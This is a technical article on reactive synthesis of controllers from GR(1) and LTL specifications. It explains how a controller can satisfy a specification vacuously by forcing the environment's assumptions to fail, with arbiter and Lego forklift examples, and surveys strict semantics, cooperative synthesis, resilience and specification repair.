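# Synthesized controllers that meet their specification by making the environment's assumptions fail

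## How a controller is built from assumptions and guarantees

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a logical specification. A reactive system, such as a circuit, a communication protocol or a robot's control program, keeps exchanging signals with its surroundings for as long as it runs, whereas a program that sorts a list reads its input, returns a result and stops. Engineers ordinarily write a controller by hand and then test or verify it against a specification. With synthesis they write only the specification, and a tool either returns a controller that satisfies it or reports that none exists. Ma’ayan and Maoz followed twenty students through a semester of this work, and they point out in *Using Reactive Synthesis* that engineers then write, read, debug and maintain the specification instead of code. The specification has to include everything they want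 from the controller, because the tool has no other information about it.

Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957. According to Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Büchi and Landweber solved it in principle in 1969 by treating it as a game, but translating their logic into automata took so much computation that practical tools remained out of reach. Pnueli and Rosner's *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989) gave the problem its modern form. Their specifications are formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing infinite runs, and their controllers must satisfy the formula whatever the environment does.

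### A game that never ends

The game has two players. The system is the controller to be built, and the environment is everything else, such as users, sensors, other machines and the weather. In each round the environment sets the inputs, then the system sets the outputs. (In some versions the system moves first, which occasionally changes who wins.) The rounds go on forever, and the system wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies the specification.

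A strategy is a rule that determines a player's next move from the history of the game. If the system has a strategy that wins against every behaviour of the environment, the specification is realizable, and the controller is a machine that implements that strategy. For LTL specifications, a finite-state machine is always enough.

Realizability is a stronger requirement than consistency. In *Synthesis of Designs*, Pnueli (2006) gives the example of a specification that requires an output to match a future input. Many runs satisfy it, so it is consistent, but a controller could produce those runs only if it knew the input in advance.

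The game does not rank winning strategies. Finkbeiner gives the example of an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource between two clients. Every request from a client must eventually be granted, and the two clients must never hold a grant at the same time. One correct controller keeps track of which clients have made requests. Another ignores the requests and gives the grant to each client in turn, forever. Both win, and the second is much simpler. Ignoring the requests does no harm here, because every client still gets the resource.

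### Always, eventually, next and weak until

LTL adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. The examples in the table are about a lift. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) also uses this small case.

| Operator | Usual letter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always p | G | p holds now and at every later step | always not (at floor 1 and at floor 2): the lift is never on two floors at once |
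| eventually p | F | p holds now or at some later step | eventually (at floor 1): the lift gets to the first floor at some time |
| next p | X | p holds at the following step | always (if at floor 1, then next (at floor 1 or at floor 2)): the lift cannot skip a floor |
| p weak until q | W | p holds at every step before q first holds, and for ever if q never does | (not moving up) weak until (button pressed): the lift does not climb before someone calls it |

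The formulas below spell out "always" because G stands for the guarantees. The combination "always eventually p" is common. It means that from every point of the run, p holds at some later point, so p holds infinitely often.

Specifications combine two kinds of property, safety and liveness. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wiltsche, 2018) traces this distinction to Lamport in 1977. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a lift skipping a floor. Any run that violates it does so after finitely many steps, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good happens eventually, or infinitely often. Every finite stretch of a run has some continuation that satisfies it, so a passenger who has waited an hour for the lift has no proof that it will never come.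 Likewise, an engineer watching a running controller cannot prove from what has happened so far that a liveness assumption has failed.

A specification with only safety properties is a poor one, because a lift that never moves breaks no safety rule. Only liveness properties require a controller to do anything.

### Why the environment needs assumptions

Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, trace the unrealizability they study to a single mistake, which is that the specification constrains the environment, whose behaviour the implementor can't control. This is easy to do by accident. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, encountered several unrealizable specifications while formalizing hardware designs, and reduced one of them to three signals. The environment sends *request* and *cancel*,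 and the system sends *grant*. Every request must be followed by a grant at some later step, but grant must stay low in the step after any cancel or grant. If the environment sends cancel at every step, grant must stay low forever, so no controller can meet the specification once the environment sends a request.

Engineers can make the specification realizable by assuming something about the environment, but the right assumption is hard to choose. Assuming that cancel never comes makes the specification realizable, but the resulting controller would ignore the cancel signal. A weaker assumption is that cancel is low at least once after each request, counting the step of the request itself. This is too weak if the system sets its output before it reads the input, because the environment can hold cancel low in the step of the request and keep it high from then on. Granting at the next step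 doesn't help, because the environment can make a second request in that step. The controller can't grant that request, first because it must pause after a grant and then because cancel stays high. The assumption is strong enough if cancel must be low at some point strictly after the request. Chatterjee and colleagues examine half a dozen variants for this example, which has only three signals, and conclude that neither "weakest" nor "desirable" is easy to define for an assumption.

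Besides making a specification realizable, assumptions affect which controller a tool builds. Wiltsche describes a toy specification with one input, *x*, whose guarantees no controller could meet until Wiltsche added the assumption that *x* is false infinitely often. Wiltsche also added the assumption that *x* is true infinitely often, because the environment should not leave *x* false for ever. The synthesis tool returned a seven-state controller that responds to *x* as required only if both assumptions hold, although a controller that needs just the first one exists. A tool will use any assumption it has if that makes the controller smaller, whatever the engineer's reason for adding it.

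### From proofs about processes to GR(1)

The division of a specification into assumptions and guarantees predates its use in synthesis and goes back to Misra and Chandy (1981). Their *Proofs of Networks of Processes* describes each process in a network by a pair of assertions, modeled on the pre- and postconditions of sequential programs. Under their definition, which Stark (1986) restates in *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties*, the guarantee holds at the start, and if the assumption has held at every earlier point in the exchange of messages, the guarantee holds up to and including the current point.

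Misra and Chandy's step-by-step reading is not quite the same as the plain implication "if A then G", where A stands for all the assumptions together and G for all the guarantees. Jonsson and Tsay show the difference in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic* with two components, one satisfying "if A then G" and the other "if G then A". These don't establish A or G, because both implications are true when A and G both fail. On the step-by-step reading, if A and G are safety properties, neither component can be the first to fail, so by induction neither ever does. The truth of the plain implication, however, depends on the whole infinite run, so a controller may break G at the fifth step and still satisfy its specification because A fails at the five-hundredth.

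Synthesis took over the plain implication, and for full LTL it is expensive: the worst-case cost grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Pnueli puts one exponential down to the translation of the formula into an automaton and the other to making that automaton deterministic. The result scared off practitioners for years. Bloem and colleagues got round it by giving up part of the logic. Their fragment, Generalized Reactivity (1) or GR(1), admits three kinds of condition on each side. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) sets out the standard form as a single implication, which in words comes to this:

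> if (the environment's initial condition, and always its safety conditions, and infinitely often each of J₁, …, Jₘ)
> then (the system's initial condition, and always its safety conditions, and infinitely often each of K₁, …, Kₙ)

In the lift example, the environment's initial condition is that nobody has pressed a button. Its safety conditions are that a call stays on until the lift arrives and then goes off. The environment has no J's. The system must start on the first floor, be on one floor at a time, move at most one floor per step and go up only if some button is on. For each floor, it must also be true infinitely often that either there is no call or the lift is there. Since a call stays on until the lift arrives, this means the lift answers every call. A further K requires the lift to return to the first floor when there are no calls.

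For GR(1), the number of symbolic steps (operations on whole sets of states) is polynomial in the number of states N, growing with m · n · N². N can be exponential in the number of signals, so large specifications remain hard. Most tools for synthesizing robot controllers work on this fragment, usually with a stricter reading of the implication in which the system must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions.

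The environment's safety conditions restrict its next inputs based on the current inputs and outputs, and each J may also include outputs. The controller's actions may therefore affect whether the environment can keep its assumptions.

### Two ways for an assumption to fail

An implication is false in one case out of four.

| A | G | "if A then G" | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | the environment kept the assumptions and the controller met the guarantees |
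| true | false | false | the controller failed |
| false | true | true | the controller met the guarantees although an assumption failed |
| false | false | true | neither side of the specification held |

In the last two rows A is false, so the specification holds whether or not G is true. The bottom row is vacuous satisfaction, where the implication is true only because A is false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) presents the same four cases as a payoff matrix, with 0 for the case where the controller fails and 1 for the other three. The matrix gives a synthesis algorithm no basis for ranking the first row above the last.

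The standard GR(1) algorithm uses that freedom by design. Bloem and colleagues explain in their 2011 paper that the extracted strategy either cycles through the liveness guarantees forever or eventually settles into a fixed routine that keeps one of the liveness assumptions from holding. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of synthesized robot supervisors, describes the same possibility in current practice, where a controller can win without meeting its liveness guarantee if it prevents the environment from satisfying a liveness assumption.

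The truth table does not show who is responsible for the failure of A. Suppose an air traffic system has to work as long as fewer than a hundred planes arrive at once, and one day more than a hundred arrive. The controller did not cause this. If it then stops serving planes altogether, it is still correct but lazy in a sense, since it could have turned one plane away or responded a little more slowly. The 2014 paper by Bloem and colleagues that gives this example also describes a football coach who promises the owners a victory provided that none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can work hard at winning, but can also escape the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

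The coach's second method is assumption falsification, in which the controller forces the environment to violate an assumption, so the specification holds without the guarantees being met. The play reaches a point from which the environment can no longer satisfy A. With a safety assumption, the environment may run out of permitted moves, and the rules of the GR(1) game then award the play to the system. With a liveness assumption, the environment can keep making permitted moves forever, but none of them leads to the state it must reach infinitely often. The lift controller cannot force either outcome, because passengers and buttons can comply with the lift's assumptions wherever the lift is.

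Telling forced failure from unforced failure requires looking at the controller's whole strategy, because the difference lies in the moves the environment could have made instead. A record of one run is not enough, since A is false in both cases and the run falls in one of the same two rows of the table. Bloem and colleagues allow that forced failure may be what the designer wants if the environment really is an opponent. In most engineering it is not an opponent, because a component's environment is often the rest of the same machine, and the assumptions describe what the other parts are meant to do.

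## An arbiter that never grants a request

One input and one output are enough for assumption falsification. Bloem and colleagues show this in their 2014 paper with an arbiter that serves a single client. The client is the environment and controls a signal *r*, which is true at the steps where it makes a request. The controller sets *g*, which is true at the steps where it gives a grant. The specification reads:

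> if (always eventually r) and always (if r, then next (not r weak until g))
> then always (if r, then next g)

The recurrence assumption is that the client makes infinitely many requests. The waiting assumption is that after a request the client makes no other until it gets a grant. If both assumptions hold, the controller must answer every request with a grant at the next step.

A controller can easily do this job by holding *g* true at every step. It needs neither assumption, because a grant then follows every request whatever the client does. But a controller that holds *g* false at every step also satisfies the specification. Both controllers are just a wire with a constant value, so even a tool that minimizes controller size may return the one that never grants.

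### Why never granting wins

Suppose *g* stays false forever and the client makes its first request at step 5. From step 6 on, the waiting assumption forbids another request until a grant comes. "Weak until" doesn't require a grant to come, so the client can satisfy this assumption only by making no more requests. The recurrence assumption then fails because the client has made only one request. If the client makes another request, the waiting assumption fails at that step. The table covers every possible run.

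| Requests in the whole run | Recurrence assumption | Waiting assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | violated | satisfied | satisfied, as there is nothing to grant |
| one | violated | satisfied | violated |
| several, but finitely many | violated | violated | violated |
| infinitely many | satisfied | violated | violated |

Every row has a violated assumption, so the implication is true in every run. An engineer could replace the guarantee with any other requirement, even a contradictory one, and the controller that never grants a request would still meet the specification.

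The problem arises only when the two assumptions are combined. Under the recurrence assumption alone, the client could keep making requests, and under the waiting assumption alone, it could make one request and wait. In either case, a controller that ignored the client would lose. Each assumption is a plausible description of a client, and an engineer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Together, they let the controller make the client fail by withholding grants, because the client can satisfy both assumptions only if it gets grants.

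### Strict semantics

In the run above, the controller violates its guarantee at step 6, before the client has violated any assumption. The client has stayed silent, as the waiting assumption requires, and the recurrence assumption is a liveness property, so it can't have failed yet. The run still satisfies the plain implication because the recurrence assumption fails over the full infinite run.

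Strict semantics doesn't accept it. In this reading of a GR(1) specification, three requirements replace the single implication, one for each kind of condition. Bloem and colleagues give the formula in their 2011 paper on GR(1), and in words it comes to this:

- Initial conditions: if the environment starts as assumed, the system starts as guaranteed.
- Safety: if the environment has started as assumed and has kept its safety conditions at every step so far, the system keeps its own safety conditions at this step.
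- Liveness: if the environment starts as assumed, keeps its safety conditions forever and satisfies each of its liveness conditions infinitely often, the system satisfies each of its own infinitely often.

The safety requirement restores Misra and Chandy's step-by-step reading. The requirement doesn't include the environment's liveness conditions, so the failure of a liveness assumption never permits the controller to violate a safety guarantee.

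"Always (if r, then next g)" is a safety guarantee, so the client can now defeat the controller that never grants by making one request and waiting. At the next step, the client has not violated any safety assumption and the grant is missing, so the controller has lost. Any controller that satisfies the strict reading must give a grant to a client that waits, and the client is then free to make another request. The client can therefore go on forever without breaking either assumption, so the controller can no longer force an assumption to fail.

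Strict semantics entered GR(1) synthesis more or less by accident. In 2006 Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar turned both sides' safety conditions into rules of the game, so breaking one is an illegal move. This simplifies the search in practice. They stated without proof that the system wins the resulting game exactly when the plain implication is realizable. Klein (2011), in *Topics in Formal Synthesis and Modeling*, proves that the system instead wins exactly when the specification is realizable under the strict semantics. The chapter grew out of Klein and Pnueli's *Revisiting Synthesis of GR(1) Specifications* (2010) and uses a counterexample by Roveri and colleagues.

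The version of that counterexample in the 2011 paper by Bloem and colleagues has one input, *x*, and one output, *y*. From the second step on, the environment must keep *x* true and the system must keep *y* equal to *x*. The environment must also ensure that *x* and *y* are equal infinitely often, and the system must ensure that *y* is false infinitely often. Under the plain implication, a controller can meet the specification by always setting *y* to the opposite of *x*. It breaks its safety guarantee at the second step, but *x* and *y* are never equal, so the liveness assumption fails. Under strict semantics, no controller meets the specification. As long as the environment keeps *x* true, the system must keep *y* true as well, so the liveness assumption holds and the system's liveness guarantee fails.

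People who agreed on the mathematics drew different conclusions from this example. Klein treats the result as a flaw in the 2006 method, which returns "unrealizable" although a controller exists. His repair adds two output variables that record whether the system has ever broken its initial condition or a safety condition, and requires both records to be clean infinitely often. This turns safety guarantees into liveness guarantees, which the system may violate if it can make the environment fail, but it also enlarges the search. Bloem and colleagues prefer the strict answer. They want the tool to report when the system can satisfy its specification only by breaking a safety guarantee. Pnueli co-wrote papers on both sides, and Klein also expects that engineers seldom want a controller that gets its environment stuck. The strict reading seems the better default, because an engineer who sees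 "unrealizable" goes back to the specification, while one who receives an arbiter that never grants a request may take it for a success.

Strict semantics is still in use. Slugs, the synthesis tool behind the robot supervisors in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, solves the strict game, and *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) uses strict realizability as its definition.

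Strict semantics, however, compares the order of failures, not their cause. The 2011 paper has an example by Maler in which each side must increase a number at every step. The environment's number has ten possible values and the system's has five, so both are bound to run out. The plain implication is realizable, since the environment is sure to fail eventually. The strict version is unrealizable, since the system fails first. Swapping the two ranges makes both versions realizable. Neither side forces the other to fail, but the strict version's realizability still depends on which fails first.

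### The same arbiter without a deadline

An order of failures exists only if failures happen at definite steps. Bloem and colleagues change one operator in the arbiter's guarantee, from "next" to "eventually":

> always (if r, then eventually g)

An engineer might well prefer this version, for instance because the resource is sometimes busy and a grant can't come at once. But the controller that never grants then wins again, even under strict semantics. The specification has no initial conditions and no longer has a safety guarantee, so the controller only has to meet the liveness requirement, which is an implication. A client that keeps the waiting assumption makes at most one request, so the recurrence assumption fails and the requirement holds without any grants.

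The standard algorithm finds this solution. GR(1) conditions can refer only to present and next values, so the engineer adds a variable, *pending*, that turns true with a request and false with a grant. The liveness assumption J₁ is "r", and the liveness guarantee K₁ is "not pending". Keeping J₁ false forever is one of the two ways to win that the algorithm looks for, and the controller can do this after the first request by withholding the grant. If the client breaks the waiting assumption, the system wins because the client has made an illegal move.

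Someone who watched this arbiter for a million steps would see one request, no grant and no violation by either side. A deadline such as "every request gets a grant within ten steps" would make the failure visible. This is a safety guarantee, and under strict semantics the controller would violate it at the tenth step if a client asked once and waited. However, the engineer would have to know a deadline that the controller can meet, and the controller would have to count the steps after a request.

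The football coach who injures a player to get out of a promise of victory would also escape under strict semantics, since the injury comes before the final whistle and the promise can't fail until then. (Two real coaches, Fiorentina's in 2012 and Nuova Cosenza's in 2013, did attack their own players, though Bloem and colleagues suppose that their motives were different.)

To exclude such controllers, a definition has to take into account what else the system could have done. The 2014 paper describes two such definitions from D'Ippolito, Braberman, Piterman and Uchitel (2013). A system is *assumption preserving* if it never prevents the environment from keeping its assumptions. It is *best effort* if it prevents this only where every other system that achieves the guarantees would have prevented it too. The arbiter that never grants a request is neither, because an arbiter that grants requests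 meets the guarantee and lets the client continue. Klein's condition of well-separation goes further and rules out specifications in which some system could force the environment to violate its assumptions.

### Four goals and two tables

Bloem and colleagues don't dispute that the silent arbiter is correct. Their complaint is that correctness is only one of the things an engineer wants, and they propose four goals:

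- Be correct: satisfy the guarantees if the environment satisfies the assumptions.
- Don't be lazy: satisfy the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when assumptions fail.
- Never give up: if no strategy can satisfy the guarantees against every environment, satisfy them when the environment's actual behaviour allows it.
- Cooperate: where possible, allow or help the environment to keep its assumptions.

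A lazy controller does not enforce guarantees that it could enforce, perhaps because an assumption has already failed for reasons outside its control. A controller that gives up does not act to satisfy guarantees that no controller could enforce. The paper's example requires that, infinitely often, an output *o* is true and an input *i* is true one step later. The environment controls *i*, so a standard tool reports "unrealizable" and returns no controller. Yet a controller that sets *o* true at every step would succeed with any environment that sets *i* true infinitely often, while one that never sets *o* true would always fail.

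The silent arbiter is lazy, since it could satisfy its guarantee at no cost, and it doesn't cooperate. The standard payoff matrix can't count either fault against it. For components that have to work together, the 2014 paper proposes different values:

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Standard value | Cooperative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfied | satisfied | 1 | 1 |
| violated | satisfied | 1 | 0.75 |
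| satisfied | violated | 0 | 0.25 |
| violated | violated | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers within a column matters. When both sides do their part, the value is 1 in both columns, but in the cooperative column every other outcome has a lower value. A run in which the controller meets its guarantees although an assumption fails drops from 1 to 0.75, because a violated assumption means that some other part of the machine has gone wrong. A run in which the environment keeps its assumptions and the controller fails rises from 0 to 0.25. This is the only outcome that the standard values count as a failure. In the cooperative column, the worst outcome is instead the one in which both sides fail, which falls from 1 to 0.

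The two constant arbiters show what the change does. One way to score a controller is by its worst run. Under the standard values, the arbiter that always grants and the arbiter that never grants both score 1. Under the cooperative values, the arbiter that always grants scores 0.75, which it gets when the client stops making requests for reasons of its own. The arbiter that never grants scores 0, which it gets as soon as the client makes one request. (If the client never makes any, the guarantee holds trivially and the value is 0.75.)

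The cooperative values can also favour an incorrect controller over a correct one. Under the original guarantee, a grant is due at the next step. An arbiter that always grants one step late violates the specification, because a client can keep both assumptions while the guarantee fails. Such a run has a value of 0.25, while an arbiter that never grants is formally correct but has a value of 0. Most clients would also prefer the late arbiter, but a synthesis tool that maximized these values could return controllers that break their specifications, so correctness has to remain a separate requirement.

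The paper also defines an intermediate set of values for controllers that should cope with errors in their environment. A run gets 2 if the guarantees hold, 1 if the assumptions and guarantees both fail, and 0 if only the guarantees fail. These values distinguish the two constant arbiters, but they don't discourage a controller from blocking its neighbour while meeting its own guarantees, since that run still gets 2.

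### When the environment is an opponent

Bloem and colleagues concede that cooperation is the wrong goal against a real opponent. In draughts, for example, a player who has no legal move loses. If a specification for a draughts program listed the opponent's legal moves as assumptions, the program could win by leaving its opponent without a legal move, which would falsify the assumptions but would not be a defect.

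The arbiter exists to serve its client, but the formula "If A then G" has the same form whether the environment is a client or an opponent. A tool given only the formula therefore has to treat the two alike. An engineer who wants the tool to treat the environment as a partner has to express that in a further requirement.

In 2014, Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches against their four goals and concluded that none met all four. No approach fully met more than two. The plain implication fully met only correctness, and strict semantics fully met correctness and partly met one other goal. Only assume-guarantee synthesis and synthesis under rationality assumptions fully met the goal of cooperation, and both treat the environment as a player with a goal of its own. Bloem and colleagues thought that a perfect solution might not exist, since the right behaviour could depend on the application,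 or that it might require too much computation.

A year later, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer presented a method in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) that they said addressed all four goals. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert) has since shown how to synthesize controllers that do not prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions, even where the specification would allow them to.

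## A Lego forklift that stopped for ever

In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) report a case of assumption falsification on a physical robot. They wanted to learn what software engineers face when they use GR(1) synthesis, so they built a forklift from Lego, wrote a specification for it and ran the synthesized controllers on the robot without editing them.

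The forklift has four sensors. A light sensor pointed at the floor detects whether the forklift is at a station, two ultrasonic sensors detect obstacles and cargo, and a touch sensor serves as an emergency button. Two motors turn the wheels and a third lifts the fork. The forklift must keep delivering cargo, but it may pick up and drop cargo only at stations, and it must not drop cargo at the station it came from. It must also not run into obstacles, and must stop when someone presses the emergency button.

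Of these requirements, only the one to keep delivering is a liveness property, and the others are safety properties. For the liveness property, the specification requires that infinitely often the forklift drops cargo, the emergency button is on, or there is a low obstacle.

The robot works in cycles. It reads its sensors, the controller takes one step, and the motors carry out the commands. In the variant that Maoz and Ringert developed first, a pause of two seconds follows, so that the robot can finish a turn or lift its fork. An early version of its specification contained two assumptions about stations:

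> always (if *stopping*, then next *station* = *station*)
>
> always (if *forwarding*, then eventually not *station*)

The standstill assumption is that the station sensor's reading does not change while the forklift is not moving. The departure assumption is that a forklift that drives forward will eventually be off the station. With the controller synthesized from this version of the specification, the forklift sometimes stopped and never moved again.

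While the forklift was on a station, the controller drove it forward. If the sensor still reported the station at the next step, the controller stopped the motors permanently. The standstill assumption then required the reading to stay the same, but the departure assumption required it to change because the forklift had driven forward. The environment could not satisfy both, so the specification held without any further deliveries.

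The arbiter without a deadline won in the same way, by withholding the grant its client was waiting for. Here, the sensor reading cannot change until the forklift moves, and the controller keeps the forklift still. Strict semantics doesn't rule this out, because standing still breaks no safety guarantee.

Unlike the arbiter's assumptions, the departure assumption describes its environment poorly. A forklift that drives forward for one step and then stops may well still be on the station. On a real floor, the forklift leaves the station if it keeps driving. The formula lacks that condition, so driving forward for one step and then stopping for ever is a winning strategy.

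### Finding the cause in 80 states

To find out why the forklift had stopped, Maoz and Ringert had their tool label every transition of the controller with the reason for including it. The GR(1) algorithm includes a transition for one of three reasons: it satisfies a liveness guarantee, brings the run closer to satisfying one, or prevents a liveness assumption from holding. Each label also names the guarantee or assumption involved, which let Maoz and Ringert trace the permanent stop to the departure assumption.

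A label of the third kind doesn't prove that something is wrong, because the algorithm uses the same kind of transition for ordinary waiting. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) gives an example in which a robot may enter a doorway only while the door is open, and the assumption is that each door is open infinitely often. While the robot waits at a closed door, it remains in states where the assumption has yet to come true, but it drives on when the door opens. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) has a cleaning robot that must visit every room infinitely often, provided that every door opens infinitely often. This robot can win by standing next to a door for ever and blocking it. Both robots stand still beside a closed door, so an engineer reading the labels still has to work out whether the environment could open it.

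The forklift's controller had only 80 states at this stage, so Maoz and Ringert could do that by hand. They then changed the departure assumption. Other assumptions in the finished specification show how to avoid the problem. One says that a loaded forklift driving forward will eventually find a station, unless it stops or goes backward. Because of this exception, stopping satisfies the assumption, so the controller can't make it fail by stopping.

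As the specification grew, the controllers became too large to inspect by hand. The tool built each final controller in a few seconds, but the one for the variant with the pause has 3,412 states, and the one for a second variant without a pause has 2,888. Unrealizable versions of the specification were also hard to inspect. For one of them, the tool produced a 3,735-state winning strategy for the environment, and the program it generated for exploring this strategy was too big to compile. Maoz and Ringert wrote that an automatic search for forced violations would have helped, and they later built a check for well-separation.

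### Corners and false readings

Some of the forklift's other failures came from assumptions that did not fit the room or the sensors. One early assumption was that turning clears the obstacle sensor at once:

> always (if *turning*, then next *sense* = clear)

Maoz and Ringert inspected the resulting controller and found nothing wrong with it. When the controller ran on the robot, the forklift turned in a corner of the room and stopped. A 90-degree turn in a corner leaves the forklift facing another wall, so the assumption was false there. The controller had not forced the assumption to fail, since in the game the environment could have reported a clear sensor after the turn.

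Replacing "next" with "eventually" solves the problem of the corner but creates another. When an obstacle blocked the forklift, it turned once, then stopped and waited for the obstacle to disappear. It is harder to say whether this violation is forced. The standstill assumption fixes only the station reading, so in the game an obstacle can disappear while the forklift stands still. The environment can therefore satisfy the assumption, and a check of the formulas for forced violations would not flag this case. In the room, the obstacle was a wall, and the reading could change only if the forklift turned again. Whether a violation counts as forced therefore depends on how much of the physical world the engineer has included in the specification.

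The variant without a pause runs a cycle about every 50 milliseconds and reads its sensors while the robot is moving, which makes the readings less reliable. In one run, the station sensor falsely detected a station and the forklift stopped to drop its cargo. The next reading, taken at rest, showed no station. This violated the standstill assumption, and the forklift went into an endless loop of stopping. In another run, an object at the edge of the ultrasonic sensor's range seemed to appear and disappear, which violated the assumption that the robot meets at most two low obstacles between stations. From then on, the forklift drove forward without stopping for obstacles. Strict semantics allows this because a safety assumption had already failed.

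To someone in the room, the forklift that stopped after a false reading would look much like the one that stopped on a station, which let it avoid its task. A program that checked the sensor readings against the safety assumptions would report the false reading within one cycle, but would never report the forklift on the station, because all its readings satisfy those assumptions.

### Tolerating a few violations

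Engineers can guard against faulty readings by synthesizing a controller that still works after a limited number of them. Ehlers and Topcu developed a method for doing this in GR(1) in 2014. As Bloem and colleagues describe it, a *k-resilient* controller meets its guarantees if at most k violations of safety assumptions occur between violation-free periods long enough for the system to recover. Often a controller can tolerate more violations of one assumption only by tolerating fewer of another. The method then presents the engineer with every combination of tolerances that no other combination improves on in all respects.

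In *DCSYNTH*, Wakankar, Pandya and Matteplackel (2017) define the recovery period as at least b consecutive steps in which the assumptions hold. They present this notion alongside simpler ones for safety properties. The last column of the table applies their definitions to the forklift, with k = 1.

| Requirement | When the controller must meet its guarantees | Effect of one false station reading |
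|---|---|---|
| Be correct | as long as the assumptions have held at every step so far | the controller has no further duties |
| Be currently correct | at every step at which the assumptions hold | the controller is free at that step only |
| k-bounded | as long as the assumptions have failed at most k times in all | none, but a second false reading frees the controller for good |
| k,b-resilient | as long as at most k failures occur between two recovery periods | none, unless a second false reading comes before b correct steps in a row |

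With cycles of 50 milliseconds and b = 20, a k,b-resilient forklift would have to cope with one false reading, provided that one second without errors followed. That would suit a sensor that makes occasional mistakes, but it would be less useful for the ultrasonic sensor, whose reading kept changing.

A k-resilient controller may have to behave differently even when nothing goes wrong, for instance by keeping further away from obstacles. In *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events*, Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit (2014) take a less demanding approach, adding recovery transitions that let the robot continue towards its goals after a violation when possible. These transitions leave the robot's normal behaviour unchanged, so it may still get into positions where it cannot recover from even one violation.

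High resilience can also be a sign that the specification is missing something. In an example by Ehlers and Raman, a robot on a grid must eventually visit a target region whenever it receives a "move it" signal, and must never hit an obstacle one cell away from that region. The assumptions are that the robot's position changes as commanded, that it never jumps by more than one cell, and that the signal comes only if the controller indicated it was ready in the previous step. Because the target is so close to the obstacle, Ehlers and Raman expected the robot to tolerate one wrong movement, but their tool reported that it could tolerate five.

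The specification did not require the robot to be ready infinitely often. A controller could prevent the signal from ever coming by never declaring itself ready, and the robot would then not need to approach the obstacle. After Ehlers and Raman added the missing guarantee, the number fell to one. No assumption fails in this example, but as with the forklift, the controller can avoid its task by preventing the event that would require it to act.

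Resilience would not have prevented the forklift from stopping for ever on the station, because no safety assumption fails there and so there is nothing to tolerate. If the sensor wrongly reported "no station" once, the departure assumption would be satisfied, and a resilient controller would have to resume its task. But the definition of resilience in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* covers only runs with finitely many glitches. After the last glitch, the controller can drive forward for a step and, if the forklift is still on the station, stop it for good, so that the departure assumption fails as before. Other methods for robust synthesis have the same limit. According to Bloem and colleagues, they tolerate violations of safety assumptions but assume that the liveness assumptions always hold.

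### Adapting the specification

Engineers can also change the specification after an assumption has failed. The method in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* starts from a realizable specification and a violation trace, which is a finite record of behaviour that breaks at least one assumption. It searches for a realizable specification whose assumptions are weakened to allow the trace and whose guarantees are unchanged or weaker. Deleting every assumption and guarantee would meet these conditions, so the method ranks the candidates and favours those closest to the original.

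The method can weaken a formula of the form "always (if p, then q)" by adding a condition to p, adding an alternative to q, or replacing q with "eventually q". One of the paper's examples is an arbiter for a shared bus, with the assumption that the bus is always active. When the bus turned out to be inactive at some step, an earlier repair method deleted both this assumption and the guarantee that the arbiter gives no grants on an inactive bus. The weaker assumption that the bus is active infinitely often is enough to keep every guarantee.

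The paper compares its method with a baseline that only deletes formulas, using five case studies. The method found a better specification each time, with guarantees equivalent to the original ones. But the search is slow. It went through 4,571 candidates for a mine pump with three signals, so engineers would have to predict failures and compute the adaptations in advance.

In the mine pump example, the controller must switch the pump on whenever the water is high and off whenever there is methane, since the pump could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, but in the violation trace they do. No controller can satisfy both guarantees at such a step. If the adapted specification keeps both guarantees and is realizable, its assumptions must fail in every run of a correct controller in which high water and methane coincide. The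 new assumptions allow the recorded trace as far as it goes, but the controller still satisfies the specification only because an assumption fails. The paper also discusses a more natural repair, which weakens a guarantee so that the pump has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane.

Adaptation can even give a controller a new way to break an assumption. Another repair that the paper considers for the bus is:

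> always (if the arbiter gives a grant, then the bus is active)

The controller decides when to give a grant, so it can make this assumption fail whenever the bus is inactive. The environment can prevent this only by keeping the bus active at every step, which is the original assumption that has just failed. Although a guarantee forbids grants on an inactive bus, such a grant would break the guarantee and the assumption at the same step, so the controller would still satisfy the specification under the plain implication.

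Other methods make repairs while the system is running. In Meng and Kress-Gazit's *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024), a robot detects violations of safety assumptions during a task and relaxes those assumptions. The method then suggests new skills that would let the robot finish the task. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies runtime repair to shields, components that keep a learning agent's actions within a specification. When a checker detects a violation, the method repairs the specification and synthesizes a new shield.

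These methods need an observed violation to start from, but a forklift that stays on its station never produces one, because no finite record can violate the departure assumption. The method in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* could in principle add an exit such as "unless it stops", since this only adds an alternative to what must eventually happen. However, no recording of the forklift would trigger the search for that repair.

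## Checking a specification before synthesis

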